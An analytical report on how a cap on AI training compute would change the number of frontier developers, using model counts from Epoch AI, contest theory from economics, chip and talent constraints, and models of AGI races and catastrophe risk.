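| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 FLOP | 4 | 21 | 33 |
| Their developers | 3 | 11 | 12 |
| Developers' home countries | 1 | 4 | 4 |
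| Models above 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Their developers | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Developers' home countries | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Seven of the twelve developers are American: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection. ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai are Chinese, Mistral is French, and Aramco is Saudi Arabia's state oil company. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33 models. The list gained twelve models in the first half of 2025 but only one new developer, Huawei, so the number of models is a poor guide to the number of entrants.

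The totals also never go down. Inflection was one of the first three developers above 10^25 FLOP, but most of its staff left for Microsoft in 2024 and it stopped competing at the frontier. Meta is on the list twice, once for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it was still training at the time and has never released.

Many entries are uncertain because developers often keep their FLOP counts secret. Where necessary, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, one of the two models listed above 10^26 FLOP, has a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so it may be below 10^26. The other, xAI's Grok-3, is well above it at 4.6 × 10^26. Another 22 models may exceed 10^25.

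For late 2026, counting companies is more practical than counting runs. Epoch AI tracks the computing capacity of five leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* mentions six leading Chinese firms, whose combined AI revenue is about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. With Mistral and perhaps one or two others, there are about a dozen serious competitors, about half the 25 in the example.

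The gap is consistent with the entry condition. Without a ceiling, a newcomer that pays for a run of 10^26 FLOP has little chance of winning because it is a factor of ten behind the leaders, whereas under a ceiling the same run would match theirs. A dozen is a reasonable count for the first year of a ceiling, unless the ceiling makes the prize much smaller. After that, the number should rise as newcomers hire people and find chips.

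### The 2025 forecasts of model counts

Two forecasts from spring 2025 of how many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP in total offer another check. Kumar and Manning assumed the world's AI computing would grow about 4.1-fold a year and divided the training share among models of different sizes according to past patterns. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from the size of the largest run and the number of notable models released each year.

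| | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) | Epoch AI, median |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | 30 |
| End of 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| End of 2028 | 81 (45–148) | – |
| End of 2029 | – | 235 |

The forecasts are similar for 2026, but both use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weak evidence. Epoch AI also projected about 10 models by the end of 2026 if investment slumped and about 80 if it boomed.

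The early results are mixed. Kumar and Manning expected the number of models above 10^25 FLOP to rise from 23 to 45 during 2025. Halfway through the year, Epoch AI's list had 33, almost exactly on course. It had two models above 10^26, while steady progress towards the forecast of seven would have meant three or four. That shortfall is too small to mean much, especially since the list includes several OpenAI and Google models without a FLOP estimate. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 10^27 was two models by the end of 2026, which fits reports that the leading models have reached roughly that size. However, the largest run in Epoch AI's summary of key findings is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26.

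Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their 90% intervals. But they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes those years, so a good result was more likely. The first half of 2025 is a fairer test, but it covers only six months.

Such a forecast counts models, so it has to be converted into developers. It estimates how many runs developers would want to make above 10^26 FLOP, and a ceiling would reduce those runs to 10^26. Epoch AI's list has 2.75 models per developer. At that ratio, Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 9 developers by the end of 2026, 17 by the end of 2027 and 29 by the end of 2028. The later figures are probably too high because the ratio rises as established developers release more models. It was only 1.9 at the end of 2024. This method still suggests faster growth than the entry condition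 does, partly because it assumes that investment keeps rising as it did without a ceiling.

### States

A government may want its own model even if it has no hope of leading. It may not trust a foreign supplier with military or intelligence work, or may fear losing access in a dispute. If b is the value of simply having the model, the government joins when b + V/n is at least c + f. If b alone exceeds $390 million, it joins no matter how many others are competing. A forecaster therefore has to assess governments one at a time instead of deriving their number from the prize.

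The effect on the total depends on whether the governments compete for the $10 billion commercial prize. If ten governments enter and each is as likely as any firm to win it, the total stays at 25, of which only 15 are firms. If the ten want models only for their own use, 25 firms still enter and the total is 35. Governments can also subsidize a firm's entry. If a government lends a national champion the chips for its training run, the champion's cost falls to $200 million, the same as if hardware were free.

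National programmes have so far worked on a smaller scale. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token of training text. By that rule, Falcon 180B, which Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute released in 2023, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Apertus, a 2025 model from two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre, took about 6 × 10^24. A run at the ceiling would use about 16 times as much compute as Apertus. India subsidises chip access for selected startups. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to develop national models but planned to reduce them to two by 2027, so not all five should be counted as lasting entrants. Aramco is the only state-owned developer on Epoch AI's list, and its model took barely more than 10^25 FLOP.

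Training Apertus would cost about $12 million at current H100 rents, so the model's existence doesn't show that Switzerland would pay $390 million to train at the ceiling. After a tenfold fall in hardware costs, though, the capped run itself would cost only $19 million, which is close to what public programmes already spend. Their main obstacle would then be other entry costs. Small countries may have some of the necessary people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks Switzerland and Singapore first in AI researchers and developers per head of population. But a high proportion of a small population may still be too few people to form a large enough team.

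### Chips, export controls and skilled people

The world has enough chips for many more developers to train at the ceiling. Kumar and Manning estimate that the models they tracked in 2023 used a total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute, little more than one run at the ceiling. If that total has since grown 4.1-fold a year, the 2026 figure is about 9 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for about 90 such runs.

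For newcomers, access to computing capacity is more of a problem than its supply. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A newcomer without its own data centre may have to rent from a company that competes with it or has invested in one of its rivals. When capacity is scarce, that company can refuse, which makes the rental price in the cost estimate irrelevant.

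American controls on advanced chip exports to China are less effective against a training run of limited size than against an attempt to build the world's largest data centre. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the difference. At $24,000 to $48,000 for an H100 with its share of the server and network, the missing $3.2 billion would buy 67,000 to 133,000 chips. A contestant needs 32,000 to finish a capped run in 90 days, so this route alone could have supplied two to four contestants. Smugglers charge more than list price, which lowers the number, but Chinese firms can also rent chips abroad or use domestic ones. Export controls would raise the cost of Chinese entry at 10^26 FLOP without preventing it.

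Skilled people may be harder to get than chips. *Keeping up with the GPTs* puts pay for junior researchers at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A team of 200 at the American rate costs $70 million a year, about a third of the $200 million in the example. As more contestants enter, they compete for the same experienced researchers, and training new ones takes years. If that competition doubled the cost of the team, the tenfold fall in the price of the run would increase the number of contestants to 34 instead of 45.

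### Copies, registers and firms that stay out

A forecaster should count each organisation once, and only if it has carried out a separate pre-training run at or near the ceiling. The easiest way to overcount is to treat fine-tuned copies of a model as the work of new entrants. Anyone can adapt an open-weight model for a tiny fraction of what its developer spent, and one large run can lead to thousands of variants. Epoch AI's forecast counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Kumar and Manning note that the European Union's rules could also apply to companies that modify someone else's model, so a register of regulated providers might include many firms that have never paid for a large run.

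Developers who keep their work private pose the opposite problem. A state that trains a model for its intelligence services may never announce it, so no list of public models would include it. Chip purchases and data-centre construction are better evidence in such cases.

A company's wealth is a poor predictor of whether it will enter. Apple's profits could pay for hundreds of capped runs a year, but in January 2026 it agreed to base its next models on Google's Gemini. Such a company compares the $390 million cost of competing with the price of buying from the winner, which is low if several developers offer similar models.

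## Calculating total spending as the field grows

When every contestant trains exactly at the ceiling, total spending is the number of contestants multiplied by what each pays. But a forecaster also needs to know whether contestants would choose to train at the ceiling, and what they would have spent without it. Both depend on how spending affects the chance of winning, which economists mostly model in one of two ways. In a lottery contest, more effort raises the chance of winning but never guarantees it. In an all-pay contest, the contestant who makes the most effort wins for certain, and everyone pays for their effort, including the losers.

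### Spending without a ceiling

In the simplest lottery contest, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A developer that spends $2 billion of the $8 billion total has a 25% chance.

Suppose n equal contestants each spend x on a training run to win a prize worth V. If one of them spends an extra dollar while the others don't, its expected winnings rise by V(n − 1)/(n²x) dollars. Spending more is worthwhile while this figure is above 1 and spending less is worthwhile while it is below 1, so spending settles where it equals 1:

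x = V(n − 1)/n²

total = nx = V(n − 1)/n

Two contestants therefore spend a total of 50% of the prize, five spend 80% and 25 spend 96%. With a prize of $10 billion, five contestants would spend $1.6 billion each.

This formula leaves out other entry costs. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, argue that the total should include them, because contests with few contestants are often expensive to enter. With four contestants, the formula gives spending of 75% of the prize. Including entry costs raises this to at least 91%, because entry must cost enough to keep out a fifth contestant.

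After paying for its training run, each contestant in this model has an expected profit of V/n², which has to cover its other entry costs. With the example's prize of $10 billion and other entry costs of $200 million, seven contestants can cover their costs, each expecting $204 million. An eighth would reduce that to $156 million. The seven spend $1.22 billion each on training runs, and their total spending, including the other entry costs, is $9.97 billion. At today's price of $190 million for 10^26 FLOP, each run would be about 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, fairly close to the current leaders' 10^27.

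Economists disagree about whether free entry raises total spending to the full value of the prize. Tullock, after whom the lottery contest is often named, objected that real contestants seem to spend far less than the prize is worth. Cornes and Hartley show that some common explanations for the gap, such as small numbers of contestants, are much weaker once entry costs are counted. However, Che and Gale (1997), in *Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained*, found that when contestants have limited budgets, spending can stay below the value of the prize even with entry. A developer may be unable to raise $1.22 billion however good its prospects. A ceiling makes this less of an obstacle, since many more developers can raise $190 million.

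### When the ceiling binds

At any given time, a ceiling on the size of a run also limits what a contestant can usefully spend on it to c, the price of a capped run. Suppose all n contestants train at the ceiling. One of them would prefer a smaller run only if its last dollar of training brought in less than a dollar of expected winnings. Everyone therefore stays at the ceiling as long as

c ≤ V(n − 1)/n²

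With a $10 billion prize, the right-hand side is $1.6 billion for five contestants, $384 million for 25 and $217 million for 45. A capped run costs $190 million now and $19 million after a tenfold fall in price. Both costs are below all three amounts, so the ceiling binds in each case.

The ceiling would be less restrictive if extra spending on training brought sharply diminishing returns. If a contestant's chance of winning depended on the square root of its spending, for example, quadrupling its spending would only double its weight in the lottery, and the limit on the right-hand side would be half as high. Without a ceiling, 25 contestants would then choose to spend $192 million each, so a ceiling of $190 million would hardly affect them. The leaders' actual runs would cost about $1.9 billion each at H100 rents, which suggests that they expect better returns than this, are competing for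 a larger prize, or both.

Klunover and Morgan (2018), in *Contests with a constrained choice set of effort*, give another reason to expect equal contestants to train at the ceiling rather than far below it. They prove that when a rule limits the efforts available to two equal contestants, both choose efforts close to those they would have chosen without the rule. The result doesn't hold when the contestants value the prize differently.

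Once the ceiling binds, total spending is

n × (c + f)

where f stands for the other entry costs. A fall in c reduces this total directly but may also increase n.

### A fixed field compared with free entry

The table compares a field fixed at five contestants with one that anyone can enter. In both cases, the prize is $10 billion and each contestant pays $200 million in other entry costs.

| | Five contestants, now | Five contestants, run ten times cheaper | Free entry, now | Free entry, run ten times cheaper |
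|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contestants | 5 | 5 | 25 | 45 |
| Spending on capped runs | $0.95 billion | $0.10 billion | $4.75 billion | $0.86 billion |
| Other entry costs | $1.00 billion | $1.00 billion | $5.00 billion | $9.00 billion |
| Total spending | $1.95 billion | $1.10 billion | $9.75 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Computation in capped runs | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP |

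With five contestants, total spending falls by 44%. With free entry, spending on capped runs falls by 82%, but total spending rises by 1% because the 20 newcomers also have to pay for staff and experiments. Total computation rises by 80%, in line with the number of runs. A correct forecast that spending on training hardware will fall therefore doesn't imply that total spending will fall.

Total spending under free entry stays close to the value of the prize because contestants join until one more would push spending above that value. The amount left over must be less than one contestant's full cost, which is $390 million at today's hardware price and $219 million after the tenfold fall. Cheaper hardware shrinks this remainder but has little other effect on the total. The value of the prize matters much more. Halving it from $10 billion to $5 billion would lower total spending to $4.68 billion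 at today's hardware price and $4.82 billion after the fall.

Each of the five protected contestants would expect a profit of $1.61 billion. Something has to stop others from entering to compete for profits that large, such as a licensing rule, a shortage of experienced researchers or cloud companies that refuse to rent out chips. If a forecaster can't name such a barrier and say how long it will last, free entry is the safer assumption.

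Some evidence from politics suggests that limits on spending attract entrants. Drazen, Limao and Stratmann (2007), in *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation*, studied American state laws that limit donations by political action committees, the organisations through which interest groups fund candidates. The laws increased the number of committees in most of these states, but not where the limits were very strict. A training-compute ceiling might also deter entry if it were so low that leadership became worth very little.

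Total spending may fall sharply just after a ceiling takes effect, because new contestants need time to hire staff and find chips. If the seven contestants from the earlier example remained the only ones and all trained at the ceiling, they would spend $2.73 billion instead of $9.97 billion. The total would then climb towards $9.75 billion as others joined. Computation would recover more slowly. The seven used about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP before the ceiling, and the capped field would reach that amount only after the tenfold fall in price, which takes 5.8 years on the central trend.

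The prize, the other entry costs and the total must all cover the same period. If leadership is worth $10 billion a year and contestants must compete for it again every year, the total is $9.75 billion a year. If $10 billion is instead the value of leading for five years, and one round of training decides the winner, the total is $9.75 billion for all five years.

### Contestants who differ

Real contestants differ in their chances of winning and in how much they want the prize, and the two differences affect total spending in opposite ways.

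In the earlier example with five established developers, each three times as likely to win as any newcomer, the tenfold fall in hardware prices raises total spending by 31%, from $5.85 billion to $7.67 billion. Before the fall, the established developers expect to win far more than they spend. Each newcomer lowers their chances of winning, so total spending becomes a larger share of the prize's value.

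Now suppose everyone has the same chance of winning, but the first contestant values the prize at $10 billion and each later one values it at $200 million less than the one before. As hardware gets cheaper, the field grows from 17 to 24 and total spending falls by 21%. Contestants join until an equal share of the prize only just covers the cost of entry, so total spending is about what the last entrant thinks the whole prize is worth. Total spending falls because cheaper hardware brings in contestants who value the prize less.

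| Free entry with | Contestants, now | Contestants, run ten times cheaper | Total spending, now | Total spending, run ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal contestants | 25 | 45 | $9.75 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Five established developers with better odds | 15 | 35 | $5.85 billion | $7.67 billion |
| Later entrants who value the prize less | 17 | 24 | $6.63 billion | $5.26 billion |

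Cornes and Hartley find that in a large lottery contest without a ceiling, the strongest type of contestant usually crowds out the others, so total spending is the same as if everyone were equal. This result requires many contestants of the strongest type. If one developer got three times as much from every dollar as anyone else, total spending would level off at about 56% of the prize as more ordinary rivals joined.

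Overconfidence can push total spending above the value of the prize. When everyone overestimates the prize by 20%, 30 equal contestants enter and spend a total of $11.7 billion. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) shows that overestimating one's own ability also raises spending in a lottery contest, unless the overconfidence is extreme for the number of contestants. In that case, each contestant thinks it is so likely to win that extra effort seems pointless. With 25 contestants, only enormous overconfidence would have that effect. Under a binding ceiling, overconfident contestants can't train larger runs, but more of them may still enter.

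### The all-pay contest

A limit on spending can raise total spending in an all-pay contest. *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) analyses a contest between two lobbyists who value a political favour differently, in which the politician gives the favour to whoever spends more. The same analysis applies to two AI developers if the larger training run always wins. The spending limit is then the price of a training run at the compute cap.

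Suppose the stronger developer values the prize at $10 billion and the weaker one at $6 billion, and ignore other entry costs for now. Without a ceiling, neither can settle on a predictable amount, because the other would spend slightly more and win. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its plan, each chooses an amount at random. The stronger developer spends $3 billion on average and wins 70% of the time. The weaker one stays out 40% of the time and spends $1.8 billion on average. For valuations v₁ and v₂, with v₁ the higher, expected total spending is

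v₂(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₁)

or $4.8 billion here. The table shows what happens as the price of a capped run falls.

| Price of a capped run | Expected total spending | Weaker developer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Above $6 billion | $4.8 billion | 30% |
| Between $3 billion and $6 billion | $4.8 billion | 30% |
| Just under $3 billion | Almost $6 billion | 50% |
| $2.4 billion | $4.8 billion | 50% |
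| $1 billion | $2 billion | 50% |
| $190 million | $0.38 billion | 50% |

If training at the ceiling costs more than $6 billion, the ceiling changes nothing because neither developer would have spent that much. Between $3 billion and $6 billion, it changes how the developers spend but not how much they spend on average. At $4 billion, for example, the stronger developer trains at the ceiling two-thirds of the time and the weaker one 40% of the time. Otherwise, each spends less than $2 billion, because a developer spending between $2 billion and $4 billion could reach the ceiling for a little more money and at least tie.

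When a training run at the ceiling costs less than $3 billion, the weaker developer always trains at the ceiling. The stronger developer isn't allowed to outspend it there, so the weaker developer can tie and get half of a $6 billion prize, which is worth more than the run costs. Total spending jumps to almost $6 billion when the price drops just below $3 billion, then falls in proportion to the price. Once the price is below $2.4 billion, total spending is lower than it would have been without a ceiling.

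The increase depends on the gap between the two valuations. It is 25% here, but would be zero if the valuations were equal and would approach 100% if the stronger developer valued the prize many times more than the weaker one did. It also occurs only when a capped run costs between $2.4 billion and $3 billion, which at today's prices means a ceiling between about 1.3 × 10^27 and 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. If hardware prices follow the central trend, the cost of a run at a fixed ceiling would fall through this range in about seven months. A run capped at 10^26 FLOP already costs far less. At that ceiling, the contest between these two developers would raise spending only if the weaker one valued the prize at between $380 million and about $710 million. Half of such a prize is less than the $390 million it would cost to enter with other entry costs included, so the weaker developer would stay out.

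Lottery contests don't have this range. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, proved that the increase Che and Gale found cannot occur in a lottery contest. With valuations of $10 billion and $6 billion, two developers would spend a total of $3.75 billion without a ceiling. The total would fall to $3.46 billion if a capped run cost $2 billion, and to $3 billion if it cost $1.5 billion. The weaker developer already has some chance of winning when it spends less than its rival, so no price suddenly gives it reason to spend much more.

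### Jumps when a contestant joins

Che and Gale also consider more than two contestants. In an all-pay contest without a ceiling, only the two who value the prize most spend anything. A ceiling lets others compete, because each can tie with the leaders by paying for a run at the ceiling. If k contestants are already at the ceiling, another joins when an equal share of the prize among k + 1 contestants is worth more to it than the run costs.

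Suppose the stronger developer has several rivals that each value the prize at about $6 billion. The second contestant joins once the cost of the run falls below $3 billion, the third below $2 billion, the fourth below $1.5 billion and the fifth below $1.2 billion.

| Price of a capped run | Contestants at the ceiling | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Just under $3 billion | 2 | $6.0 billion |
| Just over $2 billion | 2 | $4.0 billion |
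| Just under $2 billion | 3 | $6.0 billion |
| Just over $1.5 billion | 3 | $4.5 billion |
| Just under $1.5 billion | 4 | $6.0 billion |
| Just over $1.2 billion | 4 | $4.8 billion |
| Just under $1.2 billion | 5 | $6.0 billion |

Total spending therefore follows a sawtooth pattern as hardware prices steadily fall. It declines while the number of contestants stays the same, then jumps when another one joins. Two forecasters looking at the same contest a few months apart could reach opposite conclusions about the trend. The jumps get smaller as the field grows, because each newcomer adds a smaller share of the total. If later entrants value the prize less, the peaks also get lower, since the total just after each jump equals the newcomer's valuation.

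Lottery contests under a binding ceiling follow the same pattern if contestants join one at a time. In the example with 25 equal contestants, the 26th joins when the cost of the capped run falls from $190 million to just under $185 million. Total spending drops from $9.75 billion to $9.62 billion, then jumps to $10 billion. H100 rents moved by much more than that in single months of 2026, so nobody could pick out such a jump in real data. With three or four contestants, the jumps would be much easier to see, though delays in hiring and leasing would spread each one over a year or more.

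The jumps would also be less sharp if buyers preferred one contestant. Pastine and Pastine (2009) studied lobbying of a politician who already prefers one side's policy. They found that introducing a limit can raise total spending if the politician mildly prefers the policy of the side with less to gain, but that tightening a limit that already binds always reduces total spending. In AI, customers used to one developer's products may similarly prefer that developer.

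### Many contestants and rising costs

The increase that Che and Gale found depends on having few contestants. In *Bid Caps in Contests*, Olszewski and Siegel (2016) analyse all-pay contests with many contestants and many prizes. They prove that a strict, binding limit always reduces total effort if each extra unit of effort costs no more than the last.

In one of their examples, contestants' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there are half as many prizes as contestants. Without a spending limit, each contestant in the top half by valuation spends 1/2, so average spending across all contestants is 1/4. With a limit of 1/4, two-thirds of the contestants take part, but the average falls to 1/6. More contestants compete, but total spending falls by a third because the newcomers value the prize less, as in the bottom row of the earlier table.

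Olszewski and Siegel explain why two contestants can behave so differently from two thousand. In a contest between two unequal developers, each faces a different opponent, and a small change in the limit can move the weaker one from spending nothing to spending the maximum. In a large contest, everyone faces nearly the same set of rivals, so a small change in the limit changes what contestants do on average only slightly.

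The result changes when costs are convex, so that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Training may have convex costs because larger clusters are harder to run and a buyer that needs very many chips at once pays more per chip. In *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps*, Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela (2002) assumed that each contestant knows only its own valuation. They found that a limit can raise average effort when costs are convex and there are enough contestants, but never when costs are linear or concave.

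A dollar forecast has to separate effort from spending. When Olszewski and Siegel make costs convex in their example, the limit raises average effort by 7%, from 5/32 to 1/6, while average cost falls from 1/4 to 1/6. Contestants with high valuations save a lot by giving up their most expensive units of effort, and newcomers add cheaper ones. *Bid caps in large contests*, the published version of their paper, reports that strict limits always reduce total costs in large contests, whatever the shape of the cost function. Convex costs are therefore a reason to expect more computation under a ceiling, but not more spending.

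These theorems are consistent with the free-entry example, in which the ceiling reduces total spending only from $9.97 billion to $9.75 billion. The reduction is small because the example has an unlimited supply of newcomers who are as capable as the leaders and want the prize as much. If such newcomers are scarce, total spending should fall further.

### What governments and contestants know

A government setting a ceiling won't know exactly how much each developer values leadership. Matejka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, found that a lower limit can raise spending in a particular contest but always reduces it on average over the valuations the government considers possible. If two contestants' valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $10 billion, their formula gives expected spending of $2.78 billion without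 a limit and $2.51 billion with a limit of $2.5 billion. A forecaster who is similarly unsure should expect a ceiling to reduce spending when the number of contestants is fixed, but allow for some chance of an increase.

Their result assumes that the government sees the contestants as alike before it learns their valuations. *Caps in asymmetric all-pay auctions with incomplete information* shows that if the government knows in advance that one side is stronger, a limit can raise expected spending even when the two contestants don't know each other's valuations. A contest between the United States and a much weaker rival would be closer to this case than a contest between two similar American companies.

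Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech also found in laboratory all-pay contests that limits can raise total spending. Where participants departed from the theory, they mostly behaved as if they expected others to think fewer steps ahead than they themselves did. So the effect can occur with real people, not only in theory, although the stakes in the laboratory were far smaller than in a training run.

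### Ceilings that contestants can exceed at a price

Che and Gale's result holds only if the limit is strict. A developer may be able to get round a ceiling by hiding a run, paying a fine or replacing computation with less efficient inputs. In *Caps on Political Lobbying*, a comment on Che and Gale's paper, Kaplan and Wettstein analysed softer limits like this. One of their examples is the Israeli politician Ehud Barak's party, which was fined $3.2 million for breaking campaign finance law in the 1999 election.

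Kaplan and Wettstein found that if both contestants face the same costs, a soft limit leaves total spending unchanged. In the example with two developers, it remains $4.8 billion. Spending doesn't change because the contestant willing to bear the higher total cost still wins, and that cost can include fines and concealment as well as chips. The developers train smaller runs for the same money. *Bid caps in large contests* reports that soft limits also have almost no effect on total costs when there are many contestants.

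Total costs can still rise if the contestants have different costs. Che and Gale's (2006) reply, *Caps on Political Lobbying*, showed that the effect depends on whether the limit narrows the stronger contestant's advantage. Fines don't change the total. A non-monetary penalty, such as prison, raises it because the penalty adds the same burden to both sides, which shrinks the stronger side's relative cost advantage. The total also rises if the limit applies to an input the stronger side relies on more. A training-compute ceiling would have this effect if the leader's main advantage were cheap access to chips and its rival relied more on skilled researchers.

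A soft ceiling also changes the forecast for a fixed field. Without a ceiling, five equal contestants in a lottery contest would spend $9 billion, with $8 billion going to training runs and $1 billion to other entry costs. Under a strict ceiling, they would spend $1.95 billion. If uncapped inputs were good substitutes for a larger run, the five would put much of their expected profit into them, and the total could approach $9 billion again. The $1.95 billion and $1.10 billion figures are therefore best treated as minimum estimates.

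### Unequal ties and several equilibria

When everyone trains at the ceiling and ties are broken evenly, the lottery and all-pay contests give the same answer, because in both, each of the n contestants has a 1-in-n chance of winning and pays c + f. In the example, the 25 contestants stay at the ceiling as long as a capped run costs no more than $384 million in a lottery contest or $400 million in an all-pay contest. A cost of $190 million is below both limits, so a forecaster doesn't have to choose between the two models.

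Ties between AI developers may not be broken evenly, however, because customers choosing between two models trained with the same amount of compute may choose the one from the company they already use. If the stronger developer in the all-pay example won 70% of ties, a tie would be worth only $1.8 billion to the weaker one. The two would always train at the ceiling only once a capped run cost less than $1.8 billion, and they would then spend at most $3.6 billion in total instead of $6 billion. *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions* (Szech, 2015) found that each way of breaking ties leads to different equilibria. Someone who wanted to maximise spending would use an uneven tie-breaking rule and a higher cap than Che and Gale's.

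The same assumptions can allow several outcomes. If a capped run costs exactly $3 billion in Che and Gale's example, expected total spending can be anywhere from $4.8 billion to $6 billion. Klose and Kovenock showed that all-pay contests can also have several equilibria with different payoffs when the losers care who wins. States are likely to care, since a government that can't lead may strongly prefer an ally to a rival as the winner. In such cases forecasters should give a range, because even with better estimates of the prize or the price of chips, they couldn't tell which outcome the contestants will reach.

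The example has room for 25 contestants, but the calculation doesn't determine which of the interested firms they will be. If firms commit money before they can see who else is entering, 30 might enter and spend a total of $11.7 billion, or only 20 might enter and spend $7.8 billion. Public announcements of planned runs would make such mistakes less likely.

### Choosing a model

If a ceiling is low enough that all serious contestants will train at it, the forecaster should calculate total spending as n × (c + f) and focus on the number of contestants. The choice between a lottery and an all-pay contest matters mainly when the ceiling is close to what the leaders would spend anyway, or when comparing spending with and without a ceiling.

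An all-pay contest is a good model when a small lead in effort decides the outcome, as with trading systems that compete directly for the same profits. A lottery contest is better when luck matters, customers want different things, or spending predicts results poorly. AI developers as a group look more like a lottery contest. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary is xAI's Grok 4, but the companies with reported valuations of more than $1 trillion were Anthropic and OpenAI. Those valuations would be hard to explain if the largest run always won.

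The lottery contest should therefore be the default for firms, with the all-pay contest as a check. For a contest between two unequal states, the all-pay result deserves more weight, especially if each side believes that a small lead would be decisive. Even then, spending rises only if the capped run is very expensive relative to what the weaker state would gain. With the same ratio of valuations as in the example, if a state valued leadership at $600 billion, one capped run would have to cost between $240 billion and $300 billion for spending to rise.

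Che and Gale's 1997 paper shows that when contestants have limited budgets, total spending can be a larger share of the prize in a contest with an element of luck than in one where the highest effort always wins. They also point out that contestants' spending can understate the full cost when they have to borrow. If each contestant in the example borrowed $390 million for a year at 10% interest, it would owe $429 million. The field would then have room for only 23 contestants, and about $900 million of their combined costs would be interest.

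### When spending is waste

Rent dissipation differs from waste, the part of contestants' spending that produces nothing of value to anyone. Mealem and Nitzan's *Contest effort* distinguishes contests like lobbying for a monopoly, where effort is unproductive and so society would like less of it, from contests like research competitions, whose organisers want as much effort as possible.

Training AI models has features of both. Che and Gale allow for this by treating a fixed fraction of all spending as waste. If that fraction were 40%, the 25 contestants would waste $3.9 billion of their $9.75 billion, and five protected contestants would waste $0.78 billion of their $1.95 billion. But the fraction probably rises with the number of contestants, because later entrants are more likely to repeat what others have done. Suppose each contestant has an independent 10% chance of discovering an important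 improvement. The chance that at least one finds it is 41% with five contestants, 93% with 25 and 99% with 45, so the last 20 add only six percentage points.

If two states compete for a military advantage and one side's gain is the other's loss, the prize has no combined value to them. All the money they spend to win it may then be waste, even if the total is only a tenth of what each thinks the prize is worth.

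A commercial contestant that loses can still sell its model. Suppose every contestant in the example could earn $100 million from its model after the cost of serving customers, whether or not it won. The net cost of entry would be $290 million instead of $390 million, so 34 contestants would enter and spend $13.3 billion in total. Total spending would exceed the $10 billion prize without anyone expecting to lose money. After the tenfold fall in hardware prices, 84 contestants would enter and spend $18.4 billion. These figures assume that each new model could still earn $100 million, which becomes less plausible as the field grows, but total spending can rise substantially if customers pay for a large part of it.

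Competition can also shift much of the prize to users. If several developers offer models of nearly the same quality, the leader can't charge much more than the others. Suppose this halves the prize, from $10 billion to $5 billion. At today's hardware price, contestants would still spend 94% of the smaller prize. Rent dissipation would look almost as high as before, but users would keep up to $5 billion that the winner would otherwise collect.

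## Judging what a larger field does to haste and risk

In the free-entry example, cheaper hardware increases the field from 25 contestants to 45 but barely changes total spending. The larger field may still change how dangerous AI development is. A contestant under pressure can test a model less, release it sooner or move researchers from safety to capabilities, and a training-compute ceiling prevents none of this. Two economic models published in 2026 vary the number of developers. In both, more developers usually means more haste, but the effect on total risk depends on assumptions that a forecaster has to check.

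### The critical number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays success. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI is more likely to be catastrophic if it arrives.

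Each firm also expects to gain from achieving AGI only until the number of firms passes a critical level, after which each expects to lose, yet all of them keep racing. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, similarly concludes that such a race stops only if developers have to bear the cost of ruin themselves.

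Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It lowers the risk of catastrophe if there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it if there are more. A simpler race than the one in the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose a safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, and every firm loses 0.5 in a catastrophe. The winner's chance of causing a catastrophe is half the share of its resources that it put into speed. A firm that put everything into speed would succeed at a rate of 10% a year, and firms discount future payoffs at 10% a year.

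| Firms | Share spent on speed | Risk of catastrophe | Risk with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 29.7% | 26.0% |
| 4 | 67% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 8 | 72% | 36.2% | 36.8% |

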